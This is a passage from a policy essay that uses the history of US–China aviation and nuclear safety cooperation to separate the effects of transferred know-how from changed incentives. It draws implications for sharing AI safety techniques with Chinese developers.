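# What China's aviation and nuclear safety cooperation with the United States teaches about sharing AI safety techniques

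## How to tell transferred know-how from changed incentives

From the 1990s onwards, American regulators, aircraft makers and nuclear laboratories taught their Chinese counterparts how to prevent airline crashes and the theft of nuclear material. Over the same decades, China built a safety record that few outsiders expected. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that supports his research on the subject, that China has done remarkably well in high-risk technologies such as civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world. Ding hopes to learn from such cases when the United States and China could cooperate on AI. Anyone deciding whether to give Chinese developers AI safety techniques (methods for making an AI system behave as intended, or for testing, monitoring or securing it) needs to know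 what produced this record. If it was American teaching, then teaching may work again, but if it was Chinese regulators punishing airlines for unsafe practices, a developer that nobody punishes may not use the techniques it is given.

There were plausible reasons to expect accidents in China. Ding notes that scholars associate the safe running of dangerous plants with democratic institutions, a free press and a civil society that can expose violations. The Chernobyl disaster happened in the authoritarian Soviet Union and the Bhopal chemical disaster in India, a developing country, and China was both authoritarian and developing. Some warnings were more specific. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) called China's mix of reactors extremely dangerous because it combined imported French, Canadian, Russian and American designs with China's own. Dialogue Earth's *Chinese nuclear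 disaster highly probable* accused developers of cheating in the environmental assessments for several planned plants, and accused the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which licenses and inspects China's reactors, of doing nothing about it.

Yet when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was trying to help India improve its aviation safety, it held up China as the model, according to Ding. The independent, non-profit Flight Safety Foundation has also praised the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which once ran the country's airlines and now regulates them, for maintaining an extraordinary safety record during very rapid growth.

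The evidence from aviation is stronger than the evidence from nuclear power. Downer (2016) argues that regulators' calculations of extreme reliability can be accurate for aircraft but deserve distrust for reactors. Safety records are also more informative for aviation. Airlines make so many flights that a bad system soon leads to crashes, whereas a few dozen reactors could run for years without a meltdown whether the risk were tiny or merely small.

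### Where know-how ends and incentives begin

Know-how is knowledge of how to do a safety task. It includes training, written procedures and practical skill. Some of it is tacit, meaning people learn it by working together and cannot get it from documents. Incentives are what an organisation or official gains or loses depending on how safely they act, such as penalties, market access, promotion and reputation.

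In *Incentives for Nuclear Security*, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, explains why it is useful to distinguish know-how from incentives, borrowing the business saying that "performance equals ability times motivation". He was writing mainly about Russia, where American programmes were helping with material protection, control and accounting (guarding nuclear material, controlling who handles it and measuring it to detect losses). He argues that those programmes supplied equipment and training but did less well at giving people a reason to keep using them. Money a manager spends on guards is no longer available for production, and employees are unlikely to be promoted for the time they spend on security procedures.

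In practice, know-how and incentives overlap a good deal. According to Brandon Fuller in *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA worked with Chinese regulators from the mid-1990s to rewrite the aviation rule book. A rule book teaches pilots how to do something and also gives regulators grounds to penalise those who do otherwise. Similarly, training lets an inspector recognise a badly maintained engine, and her visits make it more likely that an airline will be penalised for having one. If she cannot fine anyone or ground a plane, she contributes only knowledge. She may keep even that to herself if she hopes the airline will hire her next year, a worry Bunn raises about nuclear inspectors.

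Sometimes it is hard to tell whether know-how or the right incentives are missing. In *China's Policy Failures*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, the political scientist John Yasuda recalls asking Chinese food regulators whether they would close a factory that had a 20% chance of a safety incident, then 40%, 60% and 80%. They kept asking whether the factory had produced bad food. Perhaps nobody had taught them to think about risk. But Yasuda also reports that local officials take all the blame when something goes wrong and get no praise when nothing does, which gives them little reason to think in probabilities.

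Incentives can also lead a country to seek know-how. Fuller reports that Chinese authorities welcomed the FAA's help partly because they knew the FAA might bar their airlines from American airports. Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether foreign regulators meet international oversight standards, and a country that fails can face restrictions on its flights to the United States. So a Chinese official might have attended an American course because of this threat, but gained know-how from the course itself.

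The most useful question about any reform is therefore whether it changed what people could do, what happened to them if they did not do it, or both, as many reforms did.

### Why the order matters

To illustrate Bunn's multiplication, suppose a cockpit procedure prevents 80% of a certain type of accident when crews follow it. If crews follow it on 25% of flights, it prevents 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, of those accidents. If the regulator then starts checking and fining, and crews follow the procedure on 90% of flights, it prevents 72%. In a country where nobody has the procedure, an equally strict regulator would prevent none of these accidents, because it would have no procedure to enforce.

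The credit each ingredient gets depends on which came first. If the procedure comes first, it adds 20 percentage points and later enforcement adds 52. If enforcement comes first, it adds nothing, and the procedure adds all 72 when it arrives. The end state is the same either way, so which ingredient mattered more depends on which was scarcer at the time.

Whether know-how or motivation is scarce can differ between fields and between decades. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when nuclear cooperation began, China was a latecomer in nuclear science, nuclear power, safety and security, and was eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent in all of them. On that description, China lacked know-how rather than motivation. Russia, as Bunn describes it, sounds closer to the reverse, since it had a long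 nuclear history of its own but unmotivated guards.

Enforcement can do more in practice than the example allows. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) credited Chinese regulators with slowing the growth of air travel after several accidents, and thought it no coincidence that China had not had an air carrier accident since 2004. A regulator can tell an airline to add flights more slowly without any know-how from abroad. The share of flights on which crews follow a procedure also depends on knowledge as well as motivation. Bunn cites the security manager of Seversk, one of the world's largest plutonium and enriched uranium sites, who complained that his guards were poorly trained and did not understand why particular procedures mattered. Explaining the danger to such a guard improves both his knowledge and his motivation.

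### Safety and security

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as those a cracked pipe could cause. Nuclear security deals with theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, including by employees who might smuggle out plutonium. This distinction follows the International Atomic Energy Agency's definitions, as reproduced by EPFL, a Swiss university.

Different agencies also handle nuclear safety and nuclear security, and two of them share the initials NNSA. China's nuclear safety regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, deals with accidents at reactors. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (US NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, works with other countries to secure nuclear material. Its Chinese partner has been the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), which represents the Chinese government in nuclear security cooperation.

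Aviation safety is also easier to measure than nuclear security, because investigators can count crashes but not thefts that nobody noticed. Evaluators therefore mostly have to judge nuclear security by what guards and managers do. Governments keep the details of their defences secret, which is why Bunn expects peer review between nuclear sites to be harder for security than for safety.

### Three tests

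Because the effect of know-how depends on incentives, and vice versa, the most informative periods are those when only one of them changed. The simplest way to look for these is to check when accidents fell. If Chinese airlines mainly lacked know-how, accidents should have started to fall within a few years of the trainers' arrival, regardless of what the regulator was doing. If they mainly lacked reasons to use what they knew, accidents should have stayed high until enforcement changed.

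Fuller's history partly fits the incentive explanation. Free training and help with writing rules began in the mid-1990s, but crash rates stayed high through the end of the decade and improved after China's leaders appointed a new and more powerful head of the CAAC in 2002. He both tightened enforcement and expanded foreign help, which makes their effects hard to separate. Skills also take years to spread, and a fast-growing industry keeps adding inexperienced staff. The Flight Safety Foundation editorial retells the story of a Boeing 767 whose nose gear collapsed during boarding in Beijing because of a crew mistake; most of the staff involved were trainees. Training in the 1990s may have kept a bad crash rate from getting worse, in which case the rate would have stayed flat even though the training helped.

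Even the date of the improvement is uncertain. Yasuda places China among the world's leaders in aviation safety by the early 2000s, in which case a 2002 reform could explain little of the improvement. Fuller writes that Chinese airlines became safer than American and European ones only in the late 2000s. His date fits better with the Flight Safety Foundation's remark about 2004, but a difference of a few years could change whether the improvement is attributed to know-how or to incentives.

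A second test is to compare how much organizations improved after receiving the same kind of help. If they lacked know-how, most should have improved, and those taught the most should have improved most. If they lacked incentives, those with the most to lose should have improved more, and the others should have left the manuals unused.

Chinese food exports show how hard it is to separate know-how from incentives. Yasuda agrees that the food China exports is a lot safer than the food it sells at home, although both come from the same kind of land. Export licences are hard to get, and Japanese regulators or quality inspectors often visit the farms. These checks look like incentives, but inspectors can also teach farmers better methods. Exporters are also few enough to refuse any farm they dislike, so some of the difference may only reflect which farms they picked. Comparing aviation with food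 as a whole is harder still. The same state oversees both, and aviation did far better, which counts against any theory that Chinese government as such makes safety impossible. But food production involves 200 to 300 million farmers, who can't be inspected the way airlines are. The best comparisons will be narrower, such as two airlines under one regulator or two power plants that bought the same foreign design.

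The third test is what happens when the help stops. If safe practice depended on continuing foreign expertise, it should decay slowly as trained people retire and new problems arise without foreign experts to help solve them. If foreign money and attention were the incentive, it should decay quickly, because managers no longer have a reason to appear safe. If Chinese rules and career incentives reward safety, it should change little.

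Such a withdrawal is happening now in nuclear security. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on the subject, although the Center of Excellence that the two governments opened outside Beijing ten years ago still operates and hosted unofficial expert talks (a Track II dialogue) in July. But the center's continued operation is little evidence of how well material is guarded elsewhere, and the American specialists who leave are the people best placed to notice a decline. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress) counts this cooperation among the successes of a bad period in relations, but that kind of success does not show how much harder it has become to steal nuclear material.

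### What could mislead

An airline that replaces old jets with new ones will probably have fewer crashes even if its staff learn nothing and their incentives stay the same. The effect of new equipment is hard to separate from the effects of know-how and incentives because new jets tend to come with both. The manufacturer trains the crews, and it has a commercial interest in preventing crashes.

Flying also became safer worldwide. The airlines' trade association reported the lowest accident rate in history, 60% below the previous five-year rate of one major accident per 1.7 million flights (IATA 2015). That is roughly one per four million. A fall in Chinese accidents is therefore little evidence of the effect of American help or Chinese enforcement until the change among airlines elsewhere has been subtracted.

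Crashes are rare, so luck also affects a country's record, and three years without a major accident are weak evidence of reform. At IATA's older rate, a country whose airlines make a million flights a year should expect about 1.8 major accidents in three years. If accidents happen independently, it would still have about a one in six chance of having none.

Fatal crashes are a better measure of safety than smaller incidents because they are much harder to hide. Smaller incidents are more common and would make better statistics if people reported them honestly. But Ding told Schmidt Sciences that fear of punishment was one of the main obstacles to Chinese aviation safety, and his early interviews suggest that the authorities overcame it by punishing people more heavily if they stayed silent. If that worked, the number of recorded incidents would have risen even as flying got safer.

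Another approach is to ask the people involved. In 2012, researchers at the Belfer Center, a Harvard policy institute, asked nuclear security experts in 18 countries to rate the causes of recent changes from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (the dominant cause). The one Chinese expert gave a 4 to incidents inside China, international legal obligations and demands from nuclear suppliers, and a 3 to technical cooperation or assistance from other states. Most of that points to incentives, with know-how not far behind, but it is one person's opinion. The three Russian experts often disagreed with one another about the same country, and the researchers warned that tracing the causes of policy changes is among the hardest problems in social science. They knew that the United States had pressed Belgium and France to improve security as a condition of further supply, but they could not explain why the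 Chinese expert had rated supplier demands so highly.

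## Aviation, 1979–2002: American training arrives and crashes continue

The timing test depends on when American trainers arrived. The FAA gave Chinese officials their first course in 1982, before the mid-1990s, where Fuller's account begins. Kraus's *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (2010) has a detailed chronology of what followed. She was the FAA's historian and her tone is celebratory, so her account is more useful on who signed what than on whether Chinese crews flew differently afterwards.

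### The first course and the 1986 agreement

The United States and China resumed diplomatic relations in January 1979 and signed an air services agreement in September 1980. Four months later a CAAC Boeing 747 landed in San Francisco, reopening air service between the two countries after more than thirty years. These flights gave the FAA a direct reason to care how the CAAC maintained its aircraft.

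In 1982 the head of the FAA invited a CAAC delegation to learn how his agency judges airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft's design, construction and upkeep make it fit to fly. The delegation took a five-week immersion course. The FAA then offered to help China write airworthiness regulations at China's expense. The Chinese side preferred to sign a general agreement first and settle the details later, and reaching that agreement took until 1986.

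In 1984, before the agreement was signed, the CAAC's director general, Hu Yizhou, told the FAA that the CAAC would take on regulatory duties like the FAA's. He also invited American maintenance specialists to assess the CAAC's workshops and the competence of the staff who serviced its 747s.

Donald Engen, the first FAA Administrator to visit China, described his 1985 trip in the FAA staff magazine, *World* (1985). At Beijing airport he saw a repair hangar large enough for a 747. It had no FAA certificate, but its staff were already recording all their maintenance on translated copies of FAA forms, before the two governments had agreed on how to teach Chinese mechanics. The CAAC, like the FAA, worked through regional offices, and Engen warned his hosts about the trouble that follows when one region gets a reputation for being "softer" on inspections than the others.

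The magazine said openly that the United States hoped China would use American standards, systems, and design and installation services in return. A second FAA team went to Shenzhen that spring to advise on a new airport. A State Department programme that helped American firms compete abroad paid for the trip, and China afterwards chose an American firm for the feasibility study.

Engen and Hu signed the technical cooperation agreement on 14 March 1986. It ran for five years, and the two agencies extended it in 1991 and then indefinitely in 1994. The agreement was only a framework. The projects were in annexes, and Kraus lists seven up to 1994.

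| Annex | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1986 | FAA inspection of MD-80 airliner production in Shanghai; exchanges of staff and technical information |
| 2 | 1987 | Airworthiness training |
| 3 | 1988 | Air traffic control training |
| 4 | 1988 | Planning of air traffic services |
| 5 | 1988 | Supply support |
| 6 | 1988, revised 1994 | Evaluation of flight simulators |
| 7 | 1994 | Temporary assignments of FAA staff |

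Most of this concerned building aircraft and guiding them in flight. The first annex existed because the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas was assembling airliners in Shanghai with a Chinese partner, and the FAA had to inspect the work. The simulator annex came closest to covering how pilots fly. Only in December 1994 did the two agencies sign a cooperation agreement on flight standards, the FAA's name for its oversight of how airlines operate and maintain their aircraft. By then China had suffered a run of terrible crashes, which officials blamed largely on poor flying discipline and poor maintenance.

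Cooperation on airworthiness went better. In October 1991 the two agencies signed a bilateral agreement that let them set up procedures for accepting each other's approval of particular aircraft and parts. The Chinese manufacturer Harbin applied for an American certificate for its small Y-12 aircraft in September 1992, modified the design to meet American requirements and received the certificate in March 1995, which allowed it to export the aircraft to the United States. Harbin both learned what the American rules required and stood to gain a market by meeting them, so we cannot tell from this case how much was due to know-how and how much to incentives. But the case does show that a Chinese company could meet a foreign safety standard in about two and a half years when sales depended on it.

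The FAA opened a liaison office in Beijing in December 1993. Its first representative, Fred Lee, stayed until he retired in 1996.

### The CAAC gives up its airlines

The Chinese government was breaking up the CAAC while the Americans were training it. Zhang (1997), in *Industrial Reform and Air Transport Development in China*, explains that until 1980 the CAAC was a department of the air force. It both regulated civil aviation and ran the flights, so a CAAC inspector who grounded an aircraft disrupted his own employer's schedule.

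In January 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan to separate the regulator from the operator. Six regional airlines emerged between 1987 and 1991, including Air China in Beijing, China Eastern in Shanghai and China Southern in Guangzhou. Each chose its own flight frequencies, hired its own crews and was responsible for its own profits. According to Kraus, the slimmed-down CAAC followed the FAA's model, licensing airlines, setting technical standards and monitoring safety.

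The reform left the CAAC freer to punish unsafe airlines, because it no longer had flights of its own to protect. But it also gave the airlines a reason to fly as much as possible. The CAAC still set domestic fares, so the airlines competed largely by adding routes and flights, and Zhang found that the CAAC readily approved most requests for new routes. Passenger numbers rose from 16.6 million in 1990 to 40.4 million in 1994.

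New airlines also appeared, many founded by provincial and city governments. Kraus puts the total at 40 by 1994. Zhang's list of passenger carriers for that year has only about two dozen names, so Kraus's figure probably includes some very small operators. By either count, the CAAC had gone from supervising itself to supervising dozens of companies in about seven years. In 1985, Vice Premier Li Peng had asked Engen how the FAA knew when a country had too many airlines or too few. Engen thought the question showed that Li was unfamiliar with free-market competition, but it was a reasonable question given that China would soon have dozens of airlines to regulate.

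The airlines' separation from the CAAC was also incomplete. In 1997, Zhang still described ten of the airlines as carriers under the CAAC.

### The crashes of 1992–1994

According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993), five crashes killed 310 people in China in the second half of 1992. Those deaths made up just over a fifth of the year's worldwide total from civilian air crashes, though China had only a small fraction of the world's air travel. A Russian-built jet crashed in Nanjing on 31 July, killing 107 people. A Boeing 737 crashed near Guilin on 24 November, killing all 141 on board. Crashes of two helicopters and a chartered plane killed the other 62.

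State newspapers blamed slack safety controls and violations of operating rules. China Daily wrote that some airlines had expanded in a hurry and let their pilots fly overtime to cope with 30% more passengers. A team of CAAC experts identified six problems: lax management, declining crew quality, declining maintenance, poor air traffic control, a lack of strict safety standards and overly rapid expansion. The word "declining" suggests that crews and maintenance had been better a few years earlier. If so, Chinese aviation already had some of the skill it needed and was spreading it too thinly.

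China's leaders had noticed the problem before the worst of these crashes. In late 1991 Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, demanded better airline management and warned that otherwise "things will be hopeless". After the Nanjing crash, Vice Premier Zhu Rongji said that tolerating the people responsible would be a crime, but the crashes continued.

On 6 June 1994 a China Northwest Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 broke up minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. The authorities first blamed an engine explosion, according to the Wall Street Journal report *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007). Investigators later traced the crash to the autopilot, which had separate channels for yaw, the swing of the nose to left or right, and bank, the tilt of the wings. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the probable cause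 was that someone swapped the two channels' connections during maintenance the evening before. Corrections meant for one movement therefore went to the other. The aircraft pitched up until the stall warning sounded, then rolled left and dived, falling more than 1,800 metres in 12 seconds before it began to break apart.

David Learmount, reviewing the year's accidents for Flight International magazine, thought the pilots could not be blamed for failing to save the aircraft. He hoped the official report would explain how the system of supervision and checking had failed to catch the mistake.

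Lack of know-how may well have contributed, since the mechanics apparently did not test their own work properly. American instructors who knew Boeings could not have taught them the wiring of a Tupolev, though the habit of having a second person check a repair applies to any aircraft. But according to the archive, the work was also done at an unapproved facility. If so, China already had a system for approving workshops, and the airline bypassed it. The Moscow Times' *Plane Crash Came After Servicing* reports that the aircraft had gone in for repair of unspecified malfunctions three days before the crash, and that the airline's general manager said test flying had then shown it to be satisfactory. Either he was describing a different repair or the two accounts disagree about the date.

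The authorities charged five mechanics six months after the Xi'an crash. China had already dismissed its chief airline regulator, and his successor had tried a different approach. Days before the crash, he approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents, in which pilots had shut down engines in mid-flight, scraped wingtips on landing or run off the ends of runways. Ding's point about fear of punishment applies here, because a mechanic who has seen five colleagues prosecuted has reason to be careful but also to keep quiet about his own mistakes.

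### Boeing's free courses and the new rule book

Barely a week after Xi'an, Boeing began offering free safety-management courses to hundreds of Chinese air traffic controllers and airline operations staff. For a time it also gave Chinese pilots free flight simulator hours. Pasztor reports that Boeing's executives worried that continued Chinese accidents would hurt sales, even though the company had not built the Tupolev. Boeing and its European rival Airbus later set up permanent pilot training programmes in China, and foreign experts came to train mechanics.

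The training deserves to be taken seriously despite its commercial motive, because a company that expects to sell aircraft in a country for decades has a reason to teach well and to keep teaching, which a government on a short aid budget may not. But an aircraft maker also wants to deliver aircraft, so its interests were not identical to the CAAC's. At several points Chinese officials threatened to stop deliveries of new aircraft until a multi-year safety plan was in place and they believed the airlines were taking it seriously. Pasztor gives no dates for these threats but describes them before the crashes of 2002. They are a sign that the CAAC was prepared to use a commercial penalty even while crashes continued.

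Boeing began helping China rewrite its aviation regulations before the FAA did. Chet Ekstrand, a Boeing safety expert who worked on the project, told Pasztor that the Americans argued for particular solutions and then gave the Chinese time to weigh the alternatives, rather than handing them a finished plan. This was slower than translating the American rules, but officials who have argued over a rule are more likely to understand its purpose. Ekstrand was struck by how openly the Chinese discussed their shortcomings with outsiders.

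The rewriting of the rules also came late. Nine years after the first agreement, Aviation Week & Space Technology (1995) was still describing American and Chinese work to establish a regulatory system for safer flying. Chinese airlines had more than doubled their passenger numbers since 1990, while the rules were still being written.

### Why Beijing feared the FAA country assessment

Chinese officials also wanted help with their rules because of the FAA's checks on foreign regulators. These checks cover countries that have aviation treaties with the United States, and China had signed one in 1980. According to Flight International, the FAA measures regulators against the oversight standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. The FAA assesses whether a country's regulator can license, inspect and enforce well enough to keep all its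 airlines safe, and does not grade each airline in this programme.

A failing grade could keep a country's airlines out of the American market. Learmount reported that the United States had banned several foreign airlines from its airports until their regulators improved, and that the FAA was still reviewing safety oversight in about 60 countries. Belonging to ICAO no longer guaranteed a country's airlines access to that market, and European governments were considering similar sanctions. According to Pasztor, Beijing feared losing flights and damaging its public image again. Fuller adds that Chinese authorities also thought the FAA might press American airlines not to take on Chinese partners with poor safety records. In 1999 the FAA began formally requiring American airlines that wanted to sell seats on a foreign partner's flights to prove that the partner met the FAA's safety criteria.

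Under the assessment, a careful airline can lose its American routes because its government does not inspect careless ones. Careful airlines therefore have a reason to want a stricter regulator.

In China, however, FAA restrictions could directly hurt few airlines. Zhang notes that only the three largest, Air China, China Southern and China Eastern, could fly international routes. China Northwest, which lost the Tupolev, and the new local carriers had no American flights for the FAA to restrict. The American threat mattered to them only if the CAAC responded with its own inspections and penalties. That may be part of why the threat made the CAAC willing to rewrite regulations sooner than it made maintenance in Xi'an careful.

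### A passing grade in 1997

In November 1994 David Hinson became the second FAA Administrator to visit China. He expected to agree on training in accident investigation, and talked with the CAAC about regulation, certification and sharing airspace with the military. The flight standards agreement followed in December. The two agencies set up a joint steering group on airline operations and maintenance, which met every year, and began a three-phase programme to find out what the CAAC's oversight needed. The programme included a joint safety review of the whole Chinese aviation system.

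The review team reported in March 1997 that the CAAC met international safety oversight standards and that it would need more resources to oversee Chinese aviation effectively as the industry grew.

The two findings are consistent if the standards mostly test whether a regulator has the right laws, powers and procedures. By 1997 China apparently had those, but the reviewers worried about the CAAC's capacity to keep up. Capacity is hard to classify as either know-how or incentives, since an inspector can be well trained and willing to impose penalties but still have too many airlines to visit. The effect on an airline is much the same as weak enforcement, because nobody comes to check.

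The verdict also deserves some caution, because the CAAC was partly judging itself and the FAA had by then spent more than ten years building the relationship. Still, the team did not declare the job finished, though that would have been easiest for both agencies. The passing grade probably also eased Beijing's fear of the country assessment, since both exercises concerned international oversight standards. The threat of such an assessment can push a regulator to meet the minimum, but it gives less reason to go beyond it.

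### Busan and Dalian, 2002

On 15 April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 flew into a hillside near Busan, South Korea, in gusty winds and poor visibility. The crash killed 129 people and injured 37. Investigators found that the pilots had not prepared properly for the approach and had not slowed down enough while circling over unfamiliar terrain to land. The captain kept descending although he was disoriented and had lost sight of the runway. His first officer, who had flown as a 767 copilot only twice before, was preoccupied with the weather and did not warn him in time to abandon the landing.

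The airline was one of the three with international routes to lose, and it was flying a modern American aircraft that American companies knew how to train pilots to fly. Even so, the crash cannot clearly be blamed on either a lack of know-how or poor incentives. The first officer's inexperience was a lack of know-how, since challenging a captain takes practice, as flying does. Ignorance is a harder explanation to accept for continuing a visual approach without seeing the runway, because not doing so is among the most basic things a pilot learns. But a disoriented pilot can break that rule despite knowing it and having every reason to follow it.

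A few weeks later a China Northern MD-82 crashed off Dalian, killing 112 people. Officials eventually attributed it to arson by a passenger who had taken out several life insurance policies. Better passenger screening might have stopped him, but better pilot training or stricter maintenance rules would not have, so Dalian should not count as a failure of either in the timing test. The two disasters together still brought calls for a purge of the CAAC, and its deputy director, Yang Yuanyuan, took over.

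### What the dates suggest

The Busan crash came twenty years after the FAA's first course and sixteen years after the formal agreement. On its face, this timing suggests that training alone does not explain the improvement in China's aviation safety.

Defenders of the training can point to how quickly the industry was adding inexperienced staff. *Aviation Policy and Performance in China* (Zhang, 2007) reports that passenger traffic grew by 25.3% a year from 1991 to 1995, tripling in five years. If the number of pilots grew at the same rate and nobody retired, about two-thirds of them would have had less than five years' experience at a Chinese airline by the end of that period. The true share was probably lower because airlines were also working their pilots overtime, which is itself a safety concern.

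Traffic growth also makes crash counts misleading, because if flights triple and the risk per flight stays the same, a country should expect three times as many crashes. By Zhang's figures, the fatal accident rate per flight in the 1990s was about a fifth of its 1980s level, a drop one would not expect if the early help had been useless. But a ten-year average doesn't show when in the decade the rate fell, and according to Fuller, crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s.

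The growth argument is weaker for those years, because passenger traffic grew by only 5.6% a year from 1996 to 2000. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of pilots would have had less than five years' experience. Airlines had time for the training to catch up, and if Fuller is right, crash rates were slow to fall in response.

Some of the delay may be because the relevant training began late. The early annexes concentrated on aircraft production and air traffic control, while the crashes came from the way airlines flew and repaired their aircraft. Boeing's courses and the flight standards agreement both date from 1994, about eight years before the Busan crash, whereas counting from the early annexes gives a gap of sixteen years. The copilot at Busan was on his third 767 flight and had had little time to benefit from the training. Training facilities were also still being set up in 2002.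 TDA (2002), an announcement from the US Trade and Development Agency, describes a $600,000 grant for a Flight Standards Training Center in China, which Boeing and the FAA would help to establish.

The incentive explanation also has timing problems. Jiang Zemin demanded better management in 1991, the government dismissed its chief regulator and prosecuted mechanics, and the whole industry faced the FAA's threat from 1992. If fear were enough, safety should have clearly improved by the mid-1990s. But most of these penalties followed a crash, and crashes are rare even at a badly run airline. A captain can cut corners on hundreds of flights without having one. Someone has to check ordinary flights to change what he does on them, and the 1997 review said the CAAC would need more resources for that work.

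## Aviation, 2002–2010: a stronger regulator and wider foreign help

Yang Yuanyuan took charge of the CAAC in 2002. According to Pasztor, the Communist Party leadership told him to show that China could meet world safety standards or expect another shake-up, in which he could lose his post. Yang was 51, young for the job, and a veteran airline pilot who often captained the jumbo jet that took China's president abroad. He got on well with American aviation executives.

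The threat of dismissal was not new, since China had removed a chief airline regulator in the 1990s. But Yang passed the threat on to the airlines without waiting for a crash.

### How Yang used the CAAC's powers

In AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007), William Voss, the president of the Flight Safety Foundation, explained that Yang regulated the industry's economics as well as its safety. The CAAC also had economic powers in the 1990s, but Zhang found that it readily approved most requests for new routes then. Voss thought that how Yang used his authority mattered more than how much he had.

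Yang began by temporarily banning domestic flights after midnight. The most likely benefit was that fewer crews flew tired. The CAAC also ordered more thorough searches of passengers, including their clothes and shoes, which might have stopped the arsonist at Dalian.

He then restricted the founding of new airlines and warned existing ones that he would force them out of the market if they failed to meet requirements. A new airline needs to hire pilots, mechanics and managers, often from other airlines, and it gives inspectors one more company to visit. The threat of expulsion gave airlines a reason to fix problems before they caused a crash, provided inspectors could find the problems.

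The CAAC also required new pilots to have more experience before they could carry passengers or become captains. This limited growth, because an airline that waits longer for its captains cannot add flights as quickly.

At some difficult airports, only a few specially trained pilots were allowed to land. In 2007 Yang accompanied Marion Blakey, the head of the FAA, on a demonstration flight to Jiuzhaigou, a mountain airport at about 11,000 feet. A gust rocked the aircraft on its final approach, and the pilots had to climb away and land from the other direction. Yang looked keen to take the controls, but he told Blakey afterwards that his own agency's rule had prevented him.

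A regulator can ban night flights or refuse to license an airline without foreign know-how. The rules on experience and difficult airports are a less clear case, because they require skills that someone must first teach the airlines.

Limits on growth even went against American advice. In October 2007 Andrew Steinberg, a US transport official, told CAAC and Chinese airline staff at a Boeing seminar that the United States keeps safety and economic regulation apart, and he questioned the CAAC's recent cut in flights at Beijing (*Remarks of Andrew B. Steinberg*, 2007). He was objecting to caps as a cure for congestion rather than as a safety measure. But Yang had argued for restraint because staff, air traffic control and airport roads could not support such fast growth, so congestion and safety are hard to separate.

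The effect of the restraint is less clear. Chinese airlines carried 34% more passengers in 2007 than in 2005, or about 16% more each year. In the late 1990s traffic had grown only about a third as fast, yet by Fuller's account crash rates stayed high. Slow growth alone was not enough to make flying safe. If Yang's limits helped, they probably did so by tying growth to the supply of pilots and controllers.

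The government also gave airlines more to lose. In 2002 it consolidated the industry around the three most successful carriers, according to a 2007 IATA speech in Beijing. Those three had the international routes, so more of China's flying came under companies that the FAA could hurt by restricting flights to the United States. The CAAC could also reward airlines. Steinberg noted that it had just given Chinese airlines the right to add 58 weekly flights to the United States by 2009, and that Hainan Airlines, which was not one of the three, planned to serve Seattle.

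### Pilots without rest

In 2008 the CAAC showed that it was willing to impose a commercial penalty on a powerful state company, China Eastern, which was one of the three largest carriers. On 31 March and 1 April, pilots on 18 of the airline's flights from Kunming protested by turning back in mid-air, or by reaching their destinations and flying home without letting the passengers off. The Los Angeles Times' *Skies not so bright for China pilots* reports that the CAAC fined the airline about $215,000 and took away some of its domestic routes.

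But the pilots were protesting partly about a safety rule that they said their managers ignored. Chinese regulations entitled them to two consecutive days off a week, but many said they routinely worked six days. One captain said he had gone seven months without 48 consecutive hours off. The pilots were also in dispute over pay and lifetime contracts, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. If they were telling the truth, the CAAC punished the airline for an embarrassing protest but missed the routine rest violations that had helped cause it.

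The shortage of pilots made such violations tempting. Pasztor reported that China needed nearly 9,000 new pilots within a few years and could train only some of them at home. Raising the standard for captains worsened the shortage in the short run, because airlines kept receiving new aircraft and had to fly them with their existing captains. Tian Baohua, who ran an aviation management institute in Beijing, thought Yang's restraint had not gone far enough and that the government should restrict the number of new aircraft.

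### The Aviation Cooperation Program

Foreign help grew during the same years, and Yang negotiated much of it himself. He and Blakey agreed in February 2004 to continue cooperation on flight standards, air traffic, aircraft certification, training and safety data. Two months later the FAA, the US Trade and Development Agency and American companies launched the Aviation Cooperation Program. Kraus lists ten founding companies, including Boeing, General Electric, Honeywell and United Airlines, and counts 42 by 2010.

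The programme was openly commercial. The FAA and Boeing co-chair it, and AmCham China's *U.S.-China Aviation Cooperation Program* lists promoting trade between the two countries as one of the programme's purposes. At the launch, a senior US transport official said the programme would increase awareness of American technology and product standards while promoting safer operations.

The Trade and Development Agency granted $500,000 to start the programme in 2004, $1.27 million in October 2005 and $1.69 million in 2006. These were small sums for an industry that had more than 1,000 aircraft by the end of 2006. The grants paid for American experts to advise on aircraft certification and air traffic flow, and for courses for Chinese executives.

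The first executive course took 35 people. The second, in October 2007, consisted of two weeks in China and twelve in the United States, where participants spent time with airlines and aircraft manufacturers. They studied strategic planning, project management, personnel management and air traffic systems. In that time they could also pick up tacit knowledge, such as how an American manager responds when an engineer wants to delay a flight.

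However, none of this taught flying skills, so any effect on crashes had to come through better management and oversight. The courses also came too late to have started the improvement. The grant for the first one dates from October 2005, and China's last airliner crash before Voss's column happened in November 2004. Older help, such as Boeing's courses from 1994, could still have contributed.

### The Baotou crash and the airline audits

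The aircraft that crashed in November 2004 was a Bombardier CRJ-200, one of a new generation of small regional jets. It took off from Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, in good weather and plunged into an icy lake seconds later, killing 54 people. Investigators concluded that ice on the wings probably caused the crash and that the crew had not taken the necessary precautions. Ice roughens a wing and reduces its lift, so an aircraft can stall at a speed that would normally be safe.

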